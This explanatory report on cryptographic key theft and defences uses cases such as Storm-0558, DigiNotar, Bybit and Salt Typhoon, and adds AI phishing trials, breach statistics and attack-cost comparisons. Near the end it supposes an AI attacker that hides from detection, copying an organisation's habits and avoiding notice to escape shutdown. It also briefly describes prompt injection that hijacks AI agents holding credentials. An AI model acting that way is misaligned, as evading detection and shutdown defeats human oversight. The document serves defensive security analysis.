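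Requiring several signatures works best when the signers are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three signers has an even chance of spotting a false transaction. If their chances are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight. But Bybit's signers all relied on the same web page, and if whatever fools one signer also fools the others, the false transaction gets through half the time.

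### Wiretaps built for the police

A mobile call is encrypted over the radio link, but the phone company normally decrypts it at the other end. Since 1994, American law has required phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in.

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon had broken into several American phone companies, and possibly into the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed the next month that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to learn which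 of its agents the FBI was watching.

Public statements leave it unclear how much of the eavesdropping went through the wiretap systems rather than other equipment. Either way, the hackers got calls that the phone companies could already listen to. The spare keys that Crowell wanted kept for the police would have been a similar target.

### Using a key without having it

Controlling the machine or person that uses a key is as good as having the key. Storm-0558 had a copy of Microsoft's key, but the intruder at DigiNotar only made the company's equipment sign false certificates, and the Bybit thieves only got the signers to approve a transaction. The hackers at the phone companies did not need a key because they had reached a place where the calls were already decrypted.

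A thief who copies a key can use it anywhere until the owner replaces it, while an intruder who can only use the key on the owner's systems loses control of it once the owner shuts them out. But anything the intruder signed before then may stay valid. DigiNotar's last known contact with the intruder was in late July, and the false Google certificate was still being used to deceive people in August.

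Defenders can make a key harder to copy, harder to misuse or less valuable to a thief. Each measure would have helped in only some of the cases.

### Hardware that signs on request

A hardware security module is a sealed device that creates and stores keys. A server sends it something to sign, and the module returns the signature but never the key. If Microsoft's 2016 key had existed only inside such a device, a snapshot of a server's memory could not have contained it. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends storing keys this way, though it accepts that traditional modules may not be practical for the largest services.

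DigiNotar already had a hardware security module. Fox-IT found that the intruder needed an active key inside the module to issue certificates, and that staff activated keys with smartcards. But DigiNotar's servers also signed lists of cancelled certificates automatically, so some keys had to be active even when nobody was present. While a key was active, the intruder could send the module their own signing requests. The smartcard for the authority that issued certificates for card payments had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. If so, the intruder could not have used that authority's key unless someone had left it active.

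A key that works only when someone fetches a card from a vault is very well protected against a remote attacker, but a busy website can't use one because it needs signatures at all hours. Designers can have the module that holds the website's key limit how many signatures it makes and send a record of each one to a separate computer. An attacker who needs only one false signature can stay within the limit, and the record helps only if someone notices the false entry.

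### Keys split among several holders

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people. To let any two of three people recover the key, his method treats it as the height of a straight line at step 0. If the key is 7 and the line rises by a randomly chosen 3 at each step, its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. Each person gets one of these heights as a share. Any two shares determine the line, and therefore the key, but a line through a single point could have started at any height. Real systems replace the heights with their remainders after dividing by a large prime, so a person with one share learns nothing about the key. As with the one-time pad, this holds even against an attacker with unlimited intelligence.

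The key is exposed again if the holders combine their shares on one computer, but for many schemes they can use the key without doing this. An RSA signature, for example, is roughly a document's fingerprint raised to a secret power. If the power is 103, one machine can hold 40 and another 63. Each machine raises the fingerprint to its own number, and multiplying the two results gives the fingerprint raised to the power of 103, so they can sign the document without either machine ever having the whole key.

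An attacker then has to break into several machines or deceive several people. If all the machines run the same software, one flaw may give the attacker access to all of them. If all the holders see the same false request, as at Bybit, the attacker doesn't need to break into any of their machines. Holders are better protected if they use different equipment and check what they are signing through a separate channel.

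Rivas and colleagues suggest that a separate service checking transactions against fixed rules might have prevented the Bybit theft. They also argue that the wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. A wallet that could only transfer money would have had no function for replacing its own program, and its requests would have been easier to read. A superintelligent attacker could persuade a signer that an unusual transaction was urgent, but it would have to find a flaw in the wallet's program to make the wallet do something the program doesn't allow.

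### Short-lived keys and tokens

The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests replacing signing keys automatically, for example every month. If Storm-0558 stole Microsoft's key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, monthly replacement would have made it useless long before 2023. Automation matters because people put off replacements that might cause an outage.

A short lifetime gives less protection against a thief who acts quickly or, like Walker, can keep coming back. The attackers at Safe could not pass the login check required every 12 hours, so they waited for the developer to pass it and used the open session. An AI attacker could do a great deal in the 12 hours before the next check. Checking every 12 minutes would leave less time, but it would interrupt people constantly, and tired users approve requests without reading them.

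Designers can also tie a token to one session or device. Microsoft's tokens were bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. With a bound token, the device must also prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a copied token is useless elsewhere. An attacker who controls the device can still use the token there, and someone with the signing key can still make new tokens bound to their own device.

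Google took another approach after Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2009. It records many of the tokens it issues in a database and checks for the matching entry when someone uses one. A forged token would have a valid signature but no entry, so this check would have stopped Storm-0558's tokens unless the group could also add entries to the database. The check doesn't work for other companies' services that accept a provider's tokens but can't access its records.

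### Forward secrecy

Browsers use fresh keys for each visit and then delete them. Cryptographers call the resulting protection forward secrecy. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the classic way to agree on such keys.

Suppose a browser and a server publicly agree to use powers of 5 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 23. The browser secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of 5^6, which is 8. The server secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5^15, which is 19. The browser then raises 19 to the 6th power, the server raises 8 to the 15th power, and both get a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 19 but, with numbers of realistic size, has no known practical way to find the shared 2 on an ordinary computer. The server's long-term key only signs the exchange to prove who sent the 19, so a thief who steals that key next year can't use it to recover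 the 2.

Forward secrecy protects past sessions only if the secrets used to encrypt them are deleted. Some servers keep secrets for hours or days so that returning visitors can reconnect faster, and a thief who gets those secrets can decrypt the sessions that used them. A thief with the server's long-term key can also still impersonate the server in new sessions, as attackers did with the false Google certificate used in Iran.

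Forward secrecy protects data in transit, but Storm-0558 wanted stored mail. The victims' messages had probably crossed the internet over well-encrypted connections, but they were then stored in mailboxes that Microsoft's servers could open.

### End-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and receiver's devices have the keys. The company running the service stores and forwards data it can't read, so an intruder there can't read it either. In December 2024 CISA responded to the phone company break-ins by advising senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. Well-designed apps also keep replacing their keys. If someone copies the keys from a phone once, they usually lose access to new messages after a few more in each direction, unless they still control the phone.

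The attacker can go after the account instead. In March 2026 the FBI warned that Russian intelligence services were targeting accounts on commercial messaging apps. Many apps let one person link several devices, and if an attacker can link their own device, the app will send readable copies of new messages to it. Backups are another weakness if the user stores them online and the storage company holds the key.

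Users also rely on the app's maker, whose server normally tells each phone which public key belongs to which contact. An attacker who controls the server could supply their own key and intercept messages between two people, as in the DigiNotar case. Users can prevent this by comparing a code in person, though few do. Some apps now also publish logs of users' keys that work like the certificate logs. The maker also writes the app, so an attacker who can alter an update, as the Bybit thieves altered Safe's page, can copy messages before the app encrypts them. Phones accept only updates that carry the maker's signature, so that signing key needs the same protection as Microsoft's.

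### AI systems and credentials

In June 2026 a reader commented under Schneier's essay on encryption and AI that an AI doesn't need to break access tokens if it knows how to steal them. In most of the steps in the Microsoft and Bybit cases, the attackers read documents, learned how a company's login systems worked or tried things out. Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 may have discovered by trial and error that a consumer key opened business mail. An AI system could do this kind of work against many companies at once.

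A superintelligent attacker could also be better at staying hidden. Big Yellow Taxi worked because Storm-0558's access to mailboxes looked different from normal use. The group sometimes connected through computers near its targets to blend in, and a superintelligence could study an organisation's habits and copy them more closely. It would still have trouble with defences that don't depend on spotting unusual behaviour, such as a database of issued tokens or a key kept in a vault.

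People now also give AI agents passwords and access tokens so that the agents can read mail, write software or pay bills for them. An attacker may be able to use these credentials without stealing them, by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads and follows. The owner can limit the damage by giving the agent a token that expires quickly and allows only one kind of task. For example, an attacker gains little by hijacking an agent that can read mail but cannot send it or pass on what it reads in any other way.

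## Deceiving and bribing people, and what each route costs

An attacker can get a password by tricking its owner or paying for it. Several research teams have tested how well AI systems deceive and persuade people, and security companies count how often real break-ins start this way.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, including Schneier, sent test phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. Of the people who got a generic email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% both for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient and for emails that language models had tailored after looking the person up online. When a human corrected the models' work, the rate was 56%.

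Each group had about 25 people, so the higher rates could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence that tailoring works, but weaker evidence that AI does it as well as an expert. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a larger study of 9,000 people at a university, in which the emails appeared to come from inside the organisation. The emails written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

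Trials with newer models tend to stop short of real deception. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated how suspicious three AI-written emails looked, and another group did the same for three real phishing emails. Each set was mixed with two harmless emails. The researchers did not test the emails on their intended targets, because doing so would have raised serious ethical concerns. An email that looks harmless may still fail to get a click, and a person who clicks may still not give up a password.

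AI has probably changed the cost of phishing more than its success rate. A human expert has to research every target, but Julian Hazell, then at Oxford, estimated in 2023 that a language model could write a tailored email for less than a cent.

### AI against debate champions

Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and other institutions tested persuasion more generally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

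The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than the comparison chat did, and the AI models moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Nineteen professional canvassers moved ratings 6.9 points. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no human persuader in the first two experiments who did better than the AI's average.

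The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. A typical debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far opinions moved, better than the number of true claims. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

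In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to the comparison group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

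### From an opinion to a password

An administrator is a harder target than a survey participant. The participants were paid to talk and risked at most a £1 bonus. An administrator can hang up, has rules to follow and might lose their job. Presenting a large number of facts, which worked well in the trials, could make a help-desk worker more suspicious.

In other ways a real attack is easier. The attacker needs one person to do one thing once, so it doesn't matter if the effect wears off by the next day. The attacker can also lie about who it is, which these trials did not test. A help-desk worker who resets a password for a caller posing as an employee thinks they are doing their job, so the caller doesn't have to change their mind about anything.

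In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be the company's finance chief and several colleagues. The criminals had faked all of them with AI. The employee had suspected that the first message was phishing, but the call removed his doubts.

An attacker can also keep trying until somebody reports it. Suppose each call to a company's staff has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The attacker then succeeds before the alarm about one time in six. If better persuasion raises the chance of success to 10% per call, the attacker succeeds two times in three. A moderate gain in persuasion can matter a great deal, but the trials do not show how large the gain would be against trained staff.

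### How real break-ins begin

Two large annual surveys record how break-ins start. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025.

| How the break-in began | Verizon | Mandiant |
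|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing message | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% (voice only) |
| Stolen or misused login details | 13% | 9% |
| Insider | Left out | 6% |

The rows do not match exactly, and the totals are below 100% because both companies also record other causes. Even so, both rank software flaws first. This was the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's survey that stolen login details did not rank first, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

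Results depend heavily on how a company counts. Verizon made live deception a separate category this year; without that change, the share for login details would have been 16% instead of 13%. These shares cover only the first step of a breach, and attackers misused login details at some stage in 39% of the breaches. Verizon also leaves out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders abusing their own access, so these figures provide little evidence about bribery. Most of the insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers, but Mandiant also found criminals bribing staff for their login details.

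How attackers get in also depends on the type of system. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing started 23% of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated, while software flaws started only 6%. Sophos (2026), another security company, found that guessed, stolen and phished logins dominated its own cases. Cloud customers rent software that somebody else repairs, so their logins are often the weaker point.

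Criminals' use of AI has not yet much changed the share of breaches that start with phishing. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users whom it had disciplined for misusing its models. Phishing made up 44% of the methods for getting into a system that these users had sought help with. Yet phishing started 16% of breaches in Verizon's latest survey, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI brings weak writers up to an ordinary standard, which may not be enough to fool more people. However, the survey's cases end in October 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos models appeared. A steady share of a growing number of breaches can also still mean more successful phishing.

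Neither company lists cryptanalysis among the common ways attackers get in. Verizon could record it, since VERIS, the system it uses to classify breaches, has a code for it, according to a list from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The absence of cryptanalysis from both companies' lists is good evidence that ordinary criminals do not need to break ciphers.

Breach data is much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies. Verizon counts a breach only when someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised person, and nobody could confirm that for recorded traffic decrypted in another country. If an attacker used a secret cipher break to read a password and then logged in with it, investigators would see a valid login. Mandiant typically records such a case under stolen credentials.

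### Prices for people, software and mathematics

In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customer records. The records covered 69,461 people and included addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, but no passwords or private keys. The criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase and talk customers into sending money. They also demanded $20 million for their silence. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests, and estimated that the affair would cost it between $180 million and $400 million. In a lawsuit, customers allege that one worker at an outsourcing company in India accepted $200 for each photograph of a record and sometimes took 200 photographs a day.

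A bribe can also buy direct access. In July 2025 police in São Paulo arrested an employee of C&M Software, a company that connects smaller Brazilian banks to the central bank's payment system. They said he had sold his login and helped the thieves for 15,000 reais, about $2,700. The thieves took more than 500 million reais, or roughly $90 million.

Flaws in phones cost far more. In 2019 Zerodium, a broker of unpublished flaws, offered $2 million for an iPhone attack. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker that sells such flaws to governments, advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone without its owner doing anything. In 2025 a new company in the United Arab Emirates, Advanced Security Solutions, offered up to $20 million for a tool that could break into any smartphone by text message. The rise suggests that phones have become harder to break into, though these are advertised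 offers and the brokers rarely reveal what they pay.

Electricity alone gives a rough minimum price for exhaustive search. The figures below assume chips as efficient as good bitcoin miners, at about 15 joules per trillion guesses, and electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Route | Price | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing email | Under 1 cent | One attempt |
| Photograph of a Coinbase record | $200 (alleged) | One customer's details |
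| C&M employee's login and help | About $2,700 | Access to a payment system |
| Finding the HAWK attack | About $100,000 | A method still too slow for full-size keys |
| Average search for an 80-bit key | About $130,000 | One key |
| iPhone attack | $5 million to $7 million | Access to many phones until Apple repairs the flaw |
| Average search for a 128-bit key | About $35 quintillion | One key |

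The last figure is about 300,000 times what the world economy produces in a year. The others are harder to compare. The bribe prices come from people who accepted, and leave out the cost of finding them and the risk of prison. The HAWK figure covers research that only has to be done once, whereas an attacker has to pay a new bribe for each victim.

### The cheapest route

A common rule in security is that a system is only as strong as the cheapest route into it, because a sensible attacker will take that route. A route's cost is the total cost of its steps, including failed attempts.

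Suppose a company keeps its designs in a database encrypted with AES-128, and a rival wants a copy. The first two prices here are invented.

- Tricking the help desk costs $200 a call and works once in 100 calls, so it costs $20,000 on average.
- Bribing an administrator costs $10,000 for each approach and a fee of $100,000. One in ten accepts, so the average cost is $200,000.
- An attack on an administrator's phone costs $7 million.
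- Searching for the AES key costs $35 quintillion.

The rival can therefore get the database for $20,000. Breaking the encryption is already the most expensive route, so switching to AES-256 would leave that price unchanged. If the company stopped resetting passwords by phone, the rival would have to bribe someone, which would raise the price to $200,000.

The company could next require two administrators to approve every copy of the database. If they work in fixed pairs and one in ten of them would sell, only one pair in 100 contains two sellers. The attacker would have to approach about 110 people to find that pair, at a total cost of $1.3 million including the two sellers' fees. Few companies have 100 pairs of administrators, and one of the people approached would probably report it. The two-person rule might therefore prevent bribery altogether, which would leave the phone attack as the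 cheapest.

### Whether the rule holds for an AI attacker

Those prices reflect what human attackers are good at. Many criminals can make a convincing phone call, but very few people can find a new attack on a lattice scheme. An AI that was good at both would face different prices. The model's attack on HAWK cost less than the hypothetical bribe above.

The example also has only one victim. Tricking a help desk costs about the same for each new company, but one mathematical discovery works against everyone who uses the cipher. Suppose it costs $1 billion to find a practical attack on a widely used public-key method, and $100 to run the attack on each victim's traffic. For one victim, that is far more than the $20,000 it costs to trick the help desk. For 50,000 victims, the two routes cost about the same, and for a million, the mathematical attack costs $1,100 per victim.

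Secrecy makes a mathematical attack even more attractive. Decrypting recorded traffic raises no alarm, even if the messages are years old, whereas a phone call can raise one. An alarm in one mailbox exposed Storm-0558. If an AI expected people to shut it down when they noticed it, it might put a great deal of effort into avoiding notice.

The most important reply is that there may be no faster attack to find. If a cipher's computational hardness is close to its cryptanalytic hardness, spending the billion dollars on research would achieve nothing. Nobody has shown a comparable minimum for the effort of deceiving a person, and $2,700 was enough to recruit someone at C&M. A planner choosing between the two would know that deception sometimes works, but not whether the mathematical research would succeed.

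Software flaws offer many of the same benefits of scale. One flaw in a popular product exposes thousands of organisations, and attackers often don't have to find a new one. Verizon studied flaws that the American government had listed as known to be used by attackers. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of those found in their systems, and the median time for a full repair was 43 days. An attacker would therefore weigh a mathematical attack against exploiting these flaws, as well as against phone calls.

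A mathematical attack can be detected too. The attacker first needs recordings of the encrypted messages, and getting them may mean breaking into a phone company. Forging signatures is riskier than reading messages, because a false certificate can show up in a public log. Acting on what the messages contain may also reveal that someone has read them, which is why the British took care to provide other explanations for what they had learned from Enigma.

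Given these replies, even an attacker with a secret cipher break would probably use cheaper methods for most jobs and save the break for targets it could not reach otherwise, so surveys of breaches would look much as they do now. The cheapest-route rule still holds if the attacker weighs the risk of discovery along with the expense and spreads its research spending over all its victims. But the cheapest route for a thief who wants one database may then differ from the cheapest for an attacker that wants to read everyone's traffic.

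Defenders can also change how the routes rank by cost. Schneier describes computer security as a fast arms race in which the balance can tip from defender to attacker overnight and back the next night. A company that stops phone resets benefits immediately, but replacing a widely used cipher after it fails usually takes years, and encrypted traffic recorded before the replacement stays readable. As defenders make people and software more expensive to attack, attackers have more reason to spend money on mathematics.

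### Taking people out of the path

Grant Ho and colleagues followed about 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system for eight months and reported in 2025 that training them to spot phishing barely reduced how often they fell for test emails. It is more reliable to design systems so that a deceived person has nothing useful to give away than to rely on training.

A phishing-resistant login key does this with a digital signature. The key is a small device, or a protected part of a phone or laptop, that makes a separate private key for each website. When the user logs in, the site sends a random number. The browser passes that number to the device along with the site's real address, and the device signs both. A fake site has a different address, so the device has no private key for it and will not produce a signature that the real site accepts. The private key never leaves the device,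 so the user cannot read it out to a caller as they could a six-digit code.

In the summer of 2022, one group of criminals sent text messages with links to fake login pages to employees of two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. The criminals got into Twilio's systems and reached customer data. Three Cloudflare employees also typed in their passwords, but the criminals could not log in because every employee needed a physical security key. The messages fooled people at both companies, so the keys were the main reason the outcomes differed.

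Attackers respond by bypassing the login. One group in Mandiant's cases phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and changes to the second login check. Another persuaded people by phone to authorise a fake version of a business program, which could then read the company's data. A login key would not have helped in the second case, because the victims logged in and approved the program themselves. Administrators can block that route by letting staff connect only programs from an approved list.

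Software can limit bribery in a similar way. If a support worker can open a customer's record only while that customer has an open request, the worker cannot browse for wealthy targets. A limit of 40 records a day would have stopped anyone from photographing 200 in a day. The worker could still sell the records of customers they actually help, but the attacker would need to bribe five times as many people to get the same number of records, and each of them could report the offer.

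Employees lose their login keys, so a company needs a way to replace them, which must be as strong as the keys themselves. It can give each person a spare key in advance, or require them to collect a new one in person from someone who checks their identity. Both are slow and expensive for staff who work far from an office. A large website can't check the identities of a hundred million users in person, so it usually relies on an email or a text message, which an attacker can again try to intercept or talk someone into handing over.
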